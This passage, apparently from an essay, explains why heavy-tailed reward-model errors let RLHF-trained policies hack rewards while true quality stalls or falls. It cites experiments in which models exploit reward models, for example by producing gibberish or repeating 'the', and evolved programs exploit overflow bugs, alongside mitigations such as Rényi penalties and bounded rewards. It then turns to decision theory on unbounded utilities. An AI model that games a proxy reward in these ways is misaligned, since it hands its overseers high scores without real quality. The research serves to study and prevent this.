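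10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × ln((1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.00015 nats

If the reward had a standard normal distribution instead, shifting the whole bell curve would raise its average using the fewest nats. A shift of m takes m²/2 nats, so 0.00015 nats would raise the average by only 0.017.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance after | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Gain for a normal reward at the same KL |
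|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | over 10 | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | over 10 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | over 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.0007 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | over 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.009 |

The values in the last column also limit how much true quality can improve. If quality has a standard normal distribution under the starting model, no policy within 0.00015 nats of that model can raise average quality by more than 0.017, whatever happens to the reward. If quality itself has a heavy tail, this limit doesn't apply, and a very high score might reflect a very good answer.

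The general proof works the same way. Raising the chance that the reward exceeds t from q to c/t increases the expected reward by about c, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q). For a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, ln(1/q) equals t, so the KL divergence approaches c.

Kwa and colleagues extend the proof from single numbers to language models. The extension relies on the fact that, in RLHF, each token (a word or piece of a word) is added to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore make each text more or less likely based only on that text's reward.

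With a heavy-tailed reward, then, the training objective has no maximum for any β. The usual formula for the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a heavy-tailed reward, this total is infinite, like the expected value of the St. Petersburg game. Every policy in the table has a finite value, but other policies have arbitrarily high values.

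A real language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its reward is bounded and the objective has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues still count such a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. The problem is then like Pascal's mugging, where an option maximizes the objective but is a bad choice.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. In the example, a run that samples a billion answers has only about one chance in a thousand of getting a reward above a million. Generating n answers and keeping the best is much less efficient than the policies in the table. Reaching an average reward of 22 this way takes about 154 answers each time and gives a KL divergence of about 4 nats.

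### What light tails guarantee

If the reward has a light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average reward. Kwa and colleagues also treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They prove that if the two are independent under the starting model, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's average quality grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

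The best policy's weight, e^(reward/β), equals e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). When quality and error are independent, each factor affects only its own variable, so the policy favours high quality as well as high error. For example, if quality and error are normally distributed with variances 4 and 1, average quality rises by 4/β and average error by 1/β.

The theorem requires tails lighter than every exponential, which is stricter than the usual meaning of "light". If the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the total of the weights is infinite whenever β ≤ 1, so no best policy exists for those values of β.

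If the error isn't independent of quality, light tails don't guarantee that answers with extreme rewards are good. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero unless quality lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a larger spread than quality. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward is an unbiased measure of quality. But extreme rewards are most likely to come from large errors, so nearly all answers with extreme rewards have a quality between −1 and 1.

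Tails matter in the same way if the agent picks at random among options that score above some threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that, as the threshold rises, average quality returns to where it started if the error is independent and has a sufficiently heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure. They separate a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

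*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the average goal value of the selected options still grows without limit as the threshold rises. For example, if the goal has variance 2, the gap has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, options that score above a high threshold m have an average goal value of about 2m/3. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large gaps tend to occur where the goal is low. If the gap exceeds t with probability 1/t², selection lowers the average goal value from 1, the average for options chosen at random, to about 1/m², or 0.0001 at m = 100.

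A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows the peak that a developer might see before this happens. They drew up to 65,536 options, kept the one with the highest reward, and recorded its true quality. Most of the ordinary variation in reward came from quality rather than error. With normally distributed errors, quality kept rising as the number of options grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked between 100 and 1,000 options and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, quality never rose noticeably.

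### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic starting model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal.

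Random samples reveal little about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so the team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The search found no sequence that would let a policy gain much reward while staying close to Llama. If a policy gave the best sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The divergence is this large because Llama gives the sequence a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only answers that score in the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

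These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain why earlier experiments found that true quality eventually declines under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because errors and quality aren't independent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), however, reports that gibberish could outscore GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases on a reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark.

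Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit such weaknesses and found that, under a KL penalty, its rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This is not enough to confirm the theorem's assumption, because a tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still lighter than an exponential's. The theorem also concerns the rewards of the starting model, whereas these rewards came from a model already trained to exploit errors.

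Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of a heavy tail by building one into the reward. They treated a reward model's score as true quality and added an error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained Pythia 1B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using a penalty that adjusted automatically to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later it wrote little else, and the reward passed a billion. Each additional "the" raised the reward, so training could move the model toward extreme answers gradually, without the model first having to produce one by luck.

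### A penalty that grows with rare changes

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln(the sum, over all answers x, of P(x) × (P(x)/Q(x))^(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At higher orders, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) enters as a power instead of a logarithm, so a huge increase in a rare answer's probability raises the divergence much more. In the example above, the change with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of ln 101, or about 4.6 nats.

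They prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence limits the average reward if the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as e^(−tᶿ), up to constants, for some θ above zero. The result covers many heavy tails, but not the tail 1/t², which falls more slowly than any such function.

The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on scores from a small reward model and evaluated with a stronger one. Raising the absolute value of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign made the tail heavier without changing how answers ranked. Under the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores rose and then levelled off. The same contrast appeared when the model was trained to exploit a reward model's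 weaknesses.

The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalty. It uses the same β for both penalties, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty is stronger as well as different in kind. The judge was another reward model, with errors of its own.

### Limiting the reward itself

A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, so a simpler repair is to limit the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming a learned reward before training on it in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they have since revised. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, and 50% would mean no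 change.

| Reward used in training | Limits on it | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | none | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | move during training | 0% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | none | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
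| Centred sigmoid | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

The centred sigmoid is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the score of the trained model's answer minus the score of an answer from the starting model. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the trained model's answer.

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved. The clipping range rises with the running mean of the model's scores, so a score that earned the highest possible reward early in training can fall below the bottom of the range later. The model therefore always gains by raising its scores. The reward is limited at each moment but has no fixed ceiling over the whole run. When Fu and colleagues tested fixed ceilings instead, lower ceilings led to less exploitation.

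Fixed limits aren't always enough, because the shape of the function between them also matters. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid shifted to the right, which stays between 0 and 1 but is nearly flat at first and steepest at a score of 3. The model learned slowly and then began to exploit the reward. They also found that the reward model's computed preference stopped tracking the judge's verdicts once it rose above about 0.8, which corresponds to d = 1.4. At that point the ordinary sigmoid has reached most of its maximum and begins to flatten out, while the shifted one is still at less than 1% of its maximum, so nearly all of its reward is for scores in the unreliable range.

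A ceiling also preserves the order of the answers, except where it makes them tie. If the reward model gives its highest score to nonsense, the sigmoid does too, though it weakens the incentive to find that nonsense. The KL penalty did little to compensate, because its coefficient was only 0.005. A reward between 0 and 1 can outweigh a drift of up to 1/0.005 = 200 nats, enough for a model to restrict itself to one in 10⁸⁷ of its original answers. The good result therefore depended on when training stopped as well as on the ceiling.

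Results from longer training and other algorithms support this reading. In a second epoch, the win rate fell with the score rescaled by its minimum and maximum but stayed high with the centred sigmoid. But when Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on another dataset with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, the sigmoid reward kept rising while the win rate fell. The win rate ended at about 62%, compared with 52% for the raw reward. They acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly makes the result less sensitive to when training stops.

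Averaging the weights of five reward models also helped, giving a win rate of 60.7% in the main comparison with no limit on the score. Language models judged the answers in all these tests, but in a separate check two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers, and their ratings gave win rates close to the automated judge's.

Designers also have to apply the limit to each answer's reward rather than to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average leaves the bad policies in place. With a heavy tail, a policy can bring the average arbitrarily close to the ceiling with almost no drift, so nearly every good solution to the training problem leaves quality unchanged. They also warn that a limit can distort a reward that was correct. If a trading agent's rewards are clipped to a fixed range, for example, it may have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous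 one, or a huge gain to a large one.

### Rewards that overflow

Computers store numbers in limited space, so a program can also hit a singularity in its arithmetic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how Robert Feldt used simulated evolution in 1997 to design a controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets the pressure on them. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

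The solutions applied a force too large for the simulator to store. The value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and a disastrous landing earned a perfect score. A search for high scores is especially likely to find such errors because it keeps trying values the program wasn't designed to handle.

In another of their cases, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, but the energy model didn't make sense when the distance between atoms was zero. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. In a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their boards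 to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a number above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ becomes a special value for infinity. The weight e^(reward/β) reaches that point when reward/β is about 710. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", and testing whether this value is larger than, smaller than or equal to anything always returns "false". A search that starts from an option with this value may therefore keep it, however good the alternatives are. These failures come from the number format and can occur even if the exact expected utility is finite.

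### When the learning algorithm diverges

A heavy-tailed reward can leave the objective without a maximum, whatever algorithm the developer uses. A learning algorithm can also fail when the objective is well defined. Many algorithms, including PPO, train a critic, a model that estimates future reward. These estimates guide changes to the policy, so errors in them can make the policy earn less of the reward it is meant to maximise.

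Both failures appear in one of Fu and colleagues' runs, which trained Gemma2-2B on the raw reward with A2C, another algorithm with a critic. Between roughly 15,000 and 17,000 steps, the average reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell. The algorithm was raising the reward as intended, but the reward was a poor measure of quality. Over the next 4,000 steps, the reward dropped to about 1.7. This looks like a failure of learning, because an error in the reward model can't explain a fall in the reward that the algorithm was meant to raise. With the centred sigmoid, the same run stayed stable.

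Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards make the critic's targets vary too much for it to learn them. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor. They use a g of 0.999, which gives a bound of a million, too loose to explain much by itself. GRPO, which has no critic, gained less from the sigmoid overall, and this is better evidence for their explanation.

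Value estimates can even grow without limit when no reward is large. Suppose that one situation always leads to a second, the second always ends the task, and every reward is 0. The true value of both situations is 0. An agent estimates the first at w and the second at 2w, using a single adjustable number w. Each time it learns from the first situation, it moves w a tenth of the way towards the discounted estimate for the second. With a discount factor of 0.99,

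new w = w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

After 100 such updates, w is more than 11,000 times its original size. If the agent learned equally often from the second situation, where the target is 0, w would shrink to 0 instead. The estimates diverge because the agent learns from its own estimates, uses the same number for both situations, and gets too little data from the second situation, which would correct them. Limiting the rewards can't help, since they are all 0 already.

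## What an agent must give up to keep unbounded utilities

An agent who has unbounded utilities and respects dominance values the St. Petersburg game above every possible prize in the game. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, call a prospect improper if it is better than all of its possible outcomes, or worse than all of them. A gamble with finitely many outcomes is never improper for an agent that maximises expected utility, because its expected utility is an average of the outcomes' utilities and so lies between the lowest and the highest. Most proofs that unbounded utilities conflict with other principles start from an improper prospect.

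No outcome could be exactly as good as the game. An outcome worth more than every finite prize beats every possible result of the game, so by dominance it is worth more than the game. Any other outcome is worth no more than some finite prize, and so less than the game. Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale doesn't help, because by dominance each new number is either above or below the value of the game.

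### Paying to exchange any result

An agent that would give back any win for another play would also pay a fee to do so. Suppose it has won 16 units, and someone offers it a new game in exchange for those 16 units and a fee of 100. The agent accepts, as it would if it had won 2 units or a trillion. So anyone can predict, before the first toss, that the agent will end up with a new game and 100 fewer units. The new game has the same odds as the original, so the agent gets nothing in return for the fee.

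This doesn't happen with a game that stops after forty tosses, which is worth 40. With a fee of 1, the agent would exchange a prize of 32 or less and keep a prize of 64 or more, whereas in the full game it would exchange any prize.

The agent might still come out ahead by luck, if the fresh game pays much more than the original one. Russell and Isaacs describe a case where the loss is certain. Lin values money linearly and holds ticket A for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger across town offers her 100 dollars plus ticket B, for an identical game with a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs 50 dollars, but B plus 50 dollars is still better than A, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that B has paid 16 dollars. Ticket A, whose result she doesn't know, is worth more to her than 116 dollars, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. She ends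 up with A minus 50 dollars, when she could have kept A by staying home.

If Lin could foresee this, she wouldn't make the trip. But in another version of the story, foresight costs her money. The stranger is coming to tell her what A has paid and then offer her B in exchange for A and 100 dollars. Lin can pay 50 dollars to avoid the meeting. She knows that once she hears A's result, whatever it is, she will make the exchange. Before hearing it, she prefers A minus 50 dollars to B minus 100 dollars, so she pays to avoid the meeting. Yet she could have met the stranger, refused the offer and kept A for free.

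I. J. Good proved that, under suitably ideal conditions, an agent that maximises finite expected utility never pays to avoid free information. Lin, however, does pay to avoid it. Nobody with limited funds could exploit her this way, but she can face the same problem without a swindler. For example, if the number of future lives has infinite expected value for an agent, learning the true number is bound to disappoint it.

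### Keeping to a plan

One reply is resolute choice, the view that a rational agent should choose a plan at the start and keep to it, even when it would later prefer something else. If the agent with 16 units had resolved never to exchange a prize, it would have kept its 100 units. Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to giving up, because decision theory would then guide the agent in only one special choice.

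Choosing the plan is also a problem. Exchanging only a prize of 2 is better than never exchanging, because the plans differ only when the prize is 2, and a fresh game minus 100 is better than that prize. Exchanging prizes of 2 and 4 is better still, and each higher cutoff improves the plan. But exchanging every prize is worse than exchanging none, since it gives the original odds minus 100. This resembles the deals in Hell, where each further deal helped but accepting all of them was the worst policy. A resolute agent can avoid the loss, but only by picking an arbitrary cutoff and then refusing an exchange that it would prefer to make.

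Arntzenius and colleagues would defend Lin as they defended Eve, who chose rationally at each step and was ruined because she couldn't bind herself to a plan. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence doesn't depend on infinity. It would also excuse agents that lose money through a series of choices with only finitely many possible outcomes, and many decision theorists treat those losses as evidence that something is wrong with the agent's preferences.

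### Christiano's impossibility results

The problem doesn't depend on representing preferences with numbers. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, published several results in 2022 about any agent with preferences over probability distributions. The weak version doesn't even assume that the preferences are complete or transitive. It shows that they cannot satisfy three conditions together:

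- **Antisymmetry.** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀ for certain, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁ for certain, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂ for certain, and so on.
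- **Dominance.** If an agent replaces every gamble in a mixture with a better one and keeps the probabilities the same, the new mixture is better. This holds even if the mixture contains infinitely many gambles.

To prove this, write ¼X₁ for a one-quarter chance of X₁, and take the gamble

G = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

Now replace each outcome with a coin toss between the baseline and the next outcome in the series:

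| Probability | Outcome in G | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | X₀ | ½X₀ + ½X₁ |
| ¼ | X₁ | ½X₀ + ½X₂ |
| ⅛ | X₂ | ½X₀ + ½X₄ |
| 1/16 | X₄ | ½X₀ + ½X₈ |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is better than the outcome it replaces, so by dominance the new gamble is better than G. But the new gamble gives X₁ a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼, X₂ ¼ × ½ = ⅛, X₄ 1/16, and so on. The baseline appears in every row, and its probabilities add up to ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½. These are the same probabilities as in G. The agent therefore prefers G to itself, which violates antisymmetry. If the series of outcomes ended, the proof would fail in the last row, because there would be no better outcome to toss for.

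An agent could avoid this result by giving up dominance and refusing to compare any two infinitely good gambles. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because, once its expected utility was infinite, the agent would no longer care about getting an extra dollar in every outcome. His strong version makes the result harder to avoid by including outcomes that are arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It keeps antisymmetry but replaces dominance with a weaker principle about a single fixed outcome. If every gamble in a mixture is better than that outcome, the mixture is better too, and if every gamble is worse, the mixture is worse.

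The outcomes now alternate between good and bad, and each outweighs the one before it even at half the probability. Utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on fit this description. Let the gamble H give them probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Each outcome in H is twice as likely as the next, so we can divide H into pairs in two ways:

- Starting with the first outcome, the pair 1 and −3 averages (2 × 1 − 3)/3 = −⅓, and the pair 9 and −27 averages −3. Every pair is worse than 0, so H is worse than 0.
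- Leaving the 1 by itself, the pair −3 and 9 averages (2 × −3 + 9)/3 = 1, and the pair −27 and 81 averages 9. Every part is better than 0, so H is better than 0.

Another version replaces dominance with a principle about mixtures of equally good options. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome X and each of a set of gambles, it must also be indifferent between X and any mixture of those gambles. This version also assumes that preferences are transitive, that an even chance of a better and a worse option ranks strictly between the two, and that there is an endless series of outcomes that balance exactly, such as 1, −2, 4, −8, …, again with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, ….

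If we pair the outcomes in order, starting with the 1, each pair is as good as 0, so the whole gamble is as good as 0. But if we set the 1 aside, the remaining outcomes also form pairs that are as good as 0. The gamble is then an even chance of 1 or something as good as 0, which is better than 0. The expected utility is ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + …, and its running totals alternate between ½ and 0 forever.

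Christiano notes that this principle isn't strictly weaker than the one in the strong version, but he thinks violating it would be even stranger. An agent that violated it might be willing to pay for a ticket to one gamble from a list, even though it considered each gamble on the list exactly as good as nothing.

In a follow-up, he needs only transitivity and a principle that uses "at least as good" in place of "better". If every gamble in a mixture is at least as good as a given outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise for "at most as good". For example, a gamble could have utilities of 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. Pairing the outcomes from the start makes every pair worth 0, so the gamble is at most as good as 0. Setting the 1 aside and pairing the rest makes every part worth 1, so the gamble is also at least as good as 1.

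### Giving up probability

Each of these proofs describes one gamble in two ways. In the table above, G is a single draw, while the new gamble is a draw followed by a coin toss. An agent whose preferences depend only on probabilities has to treat the two as the same option.

Christiano concludes that an agent committed to unbounded utilities may do best to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, at least when making decisions. The agent would have preferences directly over uncertain situations, and it could prefer one situation to another even if every outcome were as likely in one as in the other. He points out that lotteries aren't basic objects in the world, so an agent needn't have preferences over them.

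This avoids the contradictions, but the agent gives up a great deal. It could no longer compare two options by working out the probabilities of their outcomes, and Christiano doesn't offer another method. He has since become more willing to consider giving up dominance instead, although he still finds that jarring. The proofs also fail if the theory covers only gambles whose expected utilities converge, but then the agent can't use it to evaluate the others.

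### Savage's seventh axiom

The standard axioms already contained this conflict, though no one noticed for some time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids it only by leaving out lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. His first six axioms are enough for acts with finitely many outcomes, and the seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many. Roughly, the seventh says that if an agent thinks one act is at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act, it must think the first act is at least as good as the second. The same holds with "at most as good" in place of "at least as good".

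Peter Fishburn proved that this seemingly harmless axiom, together with Savage's other six, implies that an agent's utility is bounded. Savage didn't know this when he chose the axioms, and he included the result in the second edition of his book.

The St. Petersburg game shows why unbounded utilities conflict with Savage's seventh axiom. Let S be the ordinary game, and let S⁺ be the same game except that it pays 3 units instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads. S⁺ is better than S because it pays more with probability ½ and the same otherwise. But S is better than any finite prize, so it is better than every outcome of S⁺. By the seventh axiom, S is therefore at least as good as S⁺, which is a contradiction. If utility has a ceiling, the series of prizes needed for S doesn't exist.

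People disagree about whether this counts against unbounded utility or against the axiom. Some argue that unbounded utility isn't a coherent preference. A utility function is supposed to describe what an agent would choose, and without something like the seventh axiom, nothing guarantees that it does so for infinite gambles. On this view, the St. Petersburg paradox comes from incompatible assumptions that utility has no ceiling and that expected utility applies to every gamble.

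Defenders of unbounded utility answer that Savage didn't intend to rule it out, so the theorem shows that the axiom is stronger than it looks. They can also question the axiom's step from "S is better than every outcome of S⁺" to a conclusion about S⁺ as a whole. S is also better than every outcome of S, but that doesn't make S better than itself. The reply has some force, but it applies only to improper prospects, and the issue is whether a rational agent should have preferences that create them.

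Some preferences that imply unbounded utilities look quite reasonable. Russell and Isaacs quote an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, in which Methuselah says he would prefer any chance above zero of extra years of life to a certain dollar, provided there were enough extra years. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, his utility has no upper bound. Vann McGee argues that if utility is bounded, a thousand years of happiness starting at some future date must be worth less than a Snickers bar today. His argument assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever the rest of the person's life is like, which a defender of bounded utility could deny.

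### When infinite value is allowed

Russell and Isaacs approach the dispute through Savage's sure-thing principle, which is central to the ordinary theory. The principle applies when an agent divides the possibilities into finitely many cases. If option A is at least as good as option B in every case, then A is at least as good overall, and if A is also better in some case with positive probability, then A is better overall. Russell and Isaacs extend this to countably infinitely many cases and call the result the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

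Lin violates the extended principle. Whatever result she supposes for either ticket, A or B, she prefers the other one, so the principle would require her to prefer A to B and also B to A.

They argue that the usual reasons for the finite principle support the extended one equally well. An agent that violates either principle may carry out a plan that is certain to do worse than another available plan. The agent may pay to avoid information, or refuse advice from a friend who has the same values and knows more. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see out of the window. This argument is strong against someone who accepts the finite principle for these reasons, but it has no force against someone who rejects both principles.

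The extended principle permits infinite utilities. It rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. Russell and Isaacs call this condition Limitedness. They give the example of Maggie, who can end up at the aquarium, at the park or at home. She thinks the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so she always chooses the prospect with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom, and no real-valued utility function represents them. But they satisfy the extended principle, because neither the chance of the aquarium nor the chance of the park can keep doubling forever.

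The general theorem covers complete, transitive preferences over prospects with at most countably many outcomes. Such preferences satisfy the version of the extended principle for mixtures of lotteries exactly when they can be represented by a list of bounded utility scales ranked by priority. The agent compares prospects by their expected utility on the highest-priority scale and moves to the next scale only if the prospects tie. The list can be infinite, but it can't contain an endless series of scales that each have higher priority than the one before.

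This protects an agent from Lin's losses but doesn't stop it from taking long shots. Maggie would still give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-billion chance of going to the aquarium. It also doesn't help Methuselah, whose years of life all belong on one scale. Russell and Isaacs think his preferences are fine, but they also find the case for the extended principle strong, and they say they aren't sure what to think.

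### Happy lives in distant galaxies

An agent that places unlimited value on additional happy lives has to give up something else even if it rejects every principle about infinite mixtures. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, considers two principles that look much safer than those.

The first is stochastic dominance. One prospect is better than another if we can rearrange its outcomes among equally likely cases, without changing the probability of any outcome, so that it comes out better than the other in every case. This combines ordinary dominance with the idea that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. The second principle is separability. If an agent's choice makes no difference to a distant galaxy, then what happens there doesn't affect which of two local prospects is better.

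If only the number of happy lives matters, these two principles contradict each other. Russell's proof adapts one by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and also toss a separate bonus coin once. Three prospects create the following numbers of happy lives:

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
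|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, whatever the bonus coin shows | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X, if the bonus coin shows heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X, if the bonus coin shows tails | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y, if the bonus coin shows heads | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y, if the bonus coin shows tails | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

X creates 1 life with probability ½, 3 lives with probability ¼, 7 with probability ⅛, and so on. At each of these probabilities, X creates one life fewer than W. W is therefore better than X by stochastic dominance, and W is better than Y for the same reason.

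Suppose W happens both here and in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing the local W with X makes things worse, and then replacing the distant W with Y makes them worse again. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. This couldn't happen with finite expectations, because each replacement would lower the expected number of lives by 1.

Seidenfeld and his colleagues concluded that two prospects with the same probabilities can differ in value. Russell finds this hard to accept here, because the prospects would differ only in which coin tosses decide the number of lives. He thinks it more plausible that separability is false, or that something besides the number of lives matters. If separability is false, the choice between W and X can depend on whether another such lottery is taking place in a galaxy that the agent can't affect.

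He also proves the result without counting lives, by assuming compensation instead. This is the principle that a large enough improvement far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. An agent can keep stochastic dominance and separability by giving each galaxy its own bounded utility and adding these utilities up. Compensation then fails, because a galaxy already close to its upper bound can't improve enough to offset a large loss elsewhere.

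Restricting separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes also removes the contradiction, but together with stochastic dominance and compensation, the restricted principle implies fanaticism. For any good outcome and any chance above zero, a fanatical agent prefers that chance of some large enough finite good to the good outcome for certain. Such an agent can construct a version of the St. Petersburg game, and with it a version of Lin's problem. Russell proves that stochastic dominance and fanaticism together conflict with a reflection principle, according to which if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, then it is at least as good before the agent knows the answer. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

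A related theorem shows that impartiality, anteriority and stochastic dominance are together inconsistent when the number of lives is unlimited. Impartiality means that it makes no difference which people exist. Anteriority, which the theorem uses instead of separability, is the principle that two prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances.

One example involves groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on possible people, all of whom would have equally happy lives. Under the first plan, group n is born if the first head comes on toss n, so 2ⁿ people are born and each member of the group has a 1/2ⁿ chance of life. The second plan also uses a bonus coin to decide which of the 2 people in group 1 is born. If the first head comes on toss n, the bonus coin also decides which half of group n + 1 is born.

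Under the second plan, each person in group 1 still has a ½ chance of life, and each person in group n + 1 still has a chance of 1/2ⁿ × ½ = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Nobody's chance of being born changes, so Anteriority ranks the plans as equal. But half of group n + 1 is 2ⁿ people, and the one person from group 1 brings the total to 2ⁿ + 1. The second plan therefore produces one more happy life than the first however the coins land, so an impartial agent that accepts stochastic dominance has to prefer it.

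## Putting a ceiling on utility

Each of these contradictions needs outcomes that get better without limit, and an agent whose utility has a ceiling has no such outcomes. Suppose the agent can receive any amount x from 0 upwards, measured in happy years, lives or whatever else it values, and that its utility is

u(x) = x/(x + k)

where k is a positive number that the designer chooses. An amount of 0 has utility 0, an amount of k has utility ½, 9k has utility 0.9, and no finite amount reaches 1. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so every gamble has a finite expected utility. An offer with probability p can add at most p, whatever the prize.

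The St. Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its expected utility is

1/(2 + k) + 1/(4 + k) + 1/(8 + k) + …

With k = 100 this is about 0.062, which is the utility of 6.6 units for certain. With k = 1,000,000 it is about 0.000019, the utility of 19.4 units. The choice of k matters more for other gambles:

| | k = 100 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price of the St. Petersburg game | 6.6 units | 19.4 units |
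| Chance of 10,000 units that is as good as 50 for certain | 34% | 0.5% |
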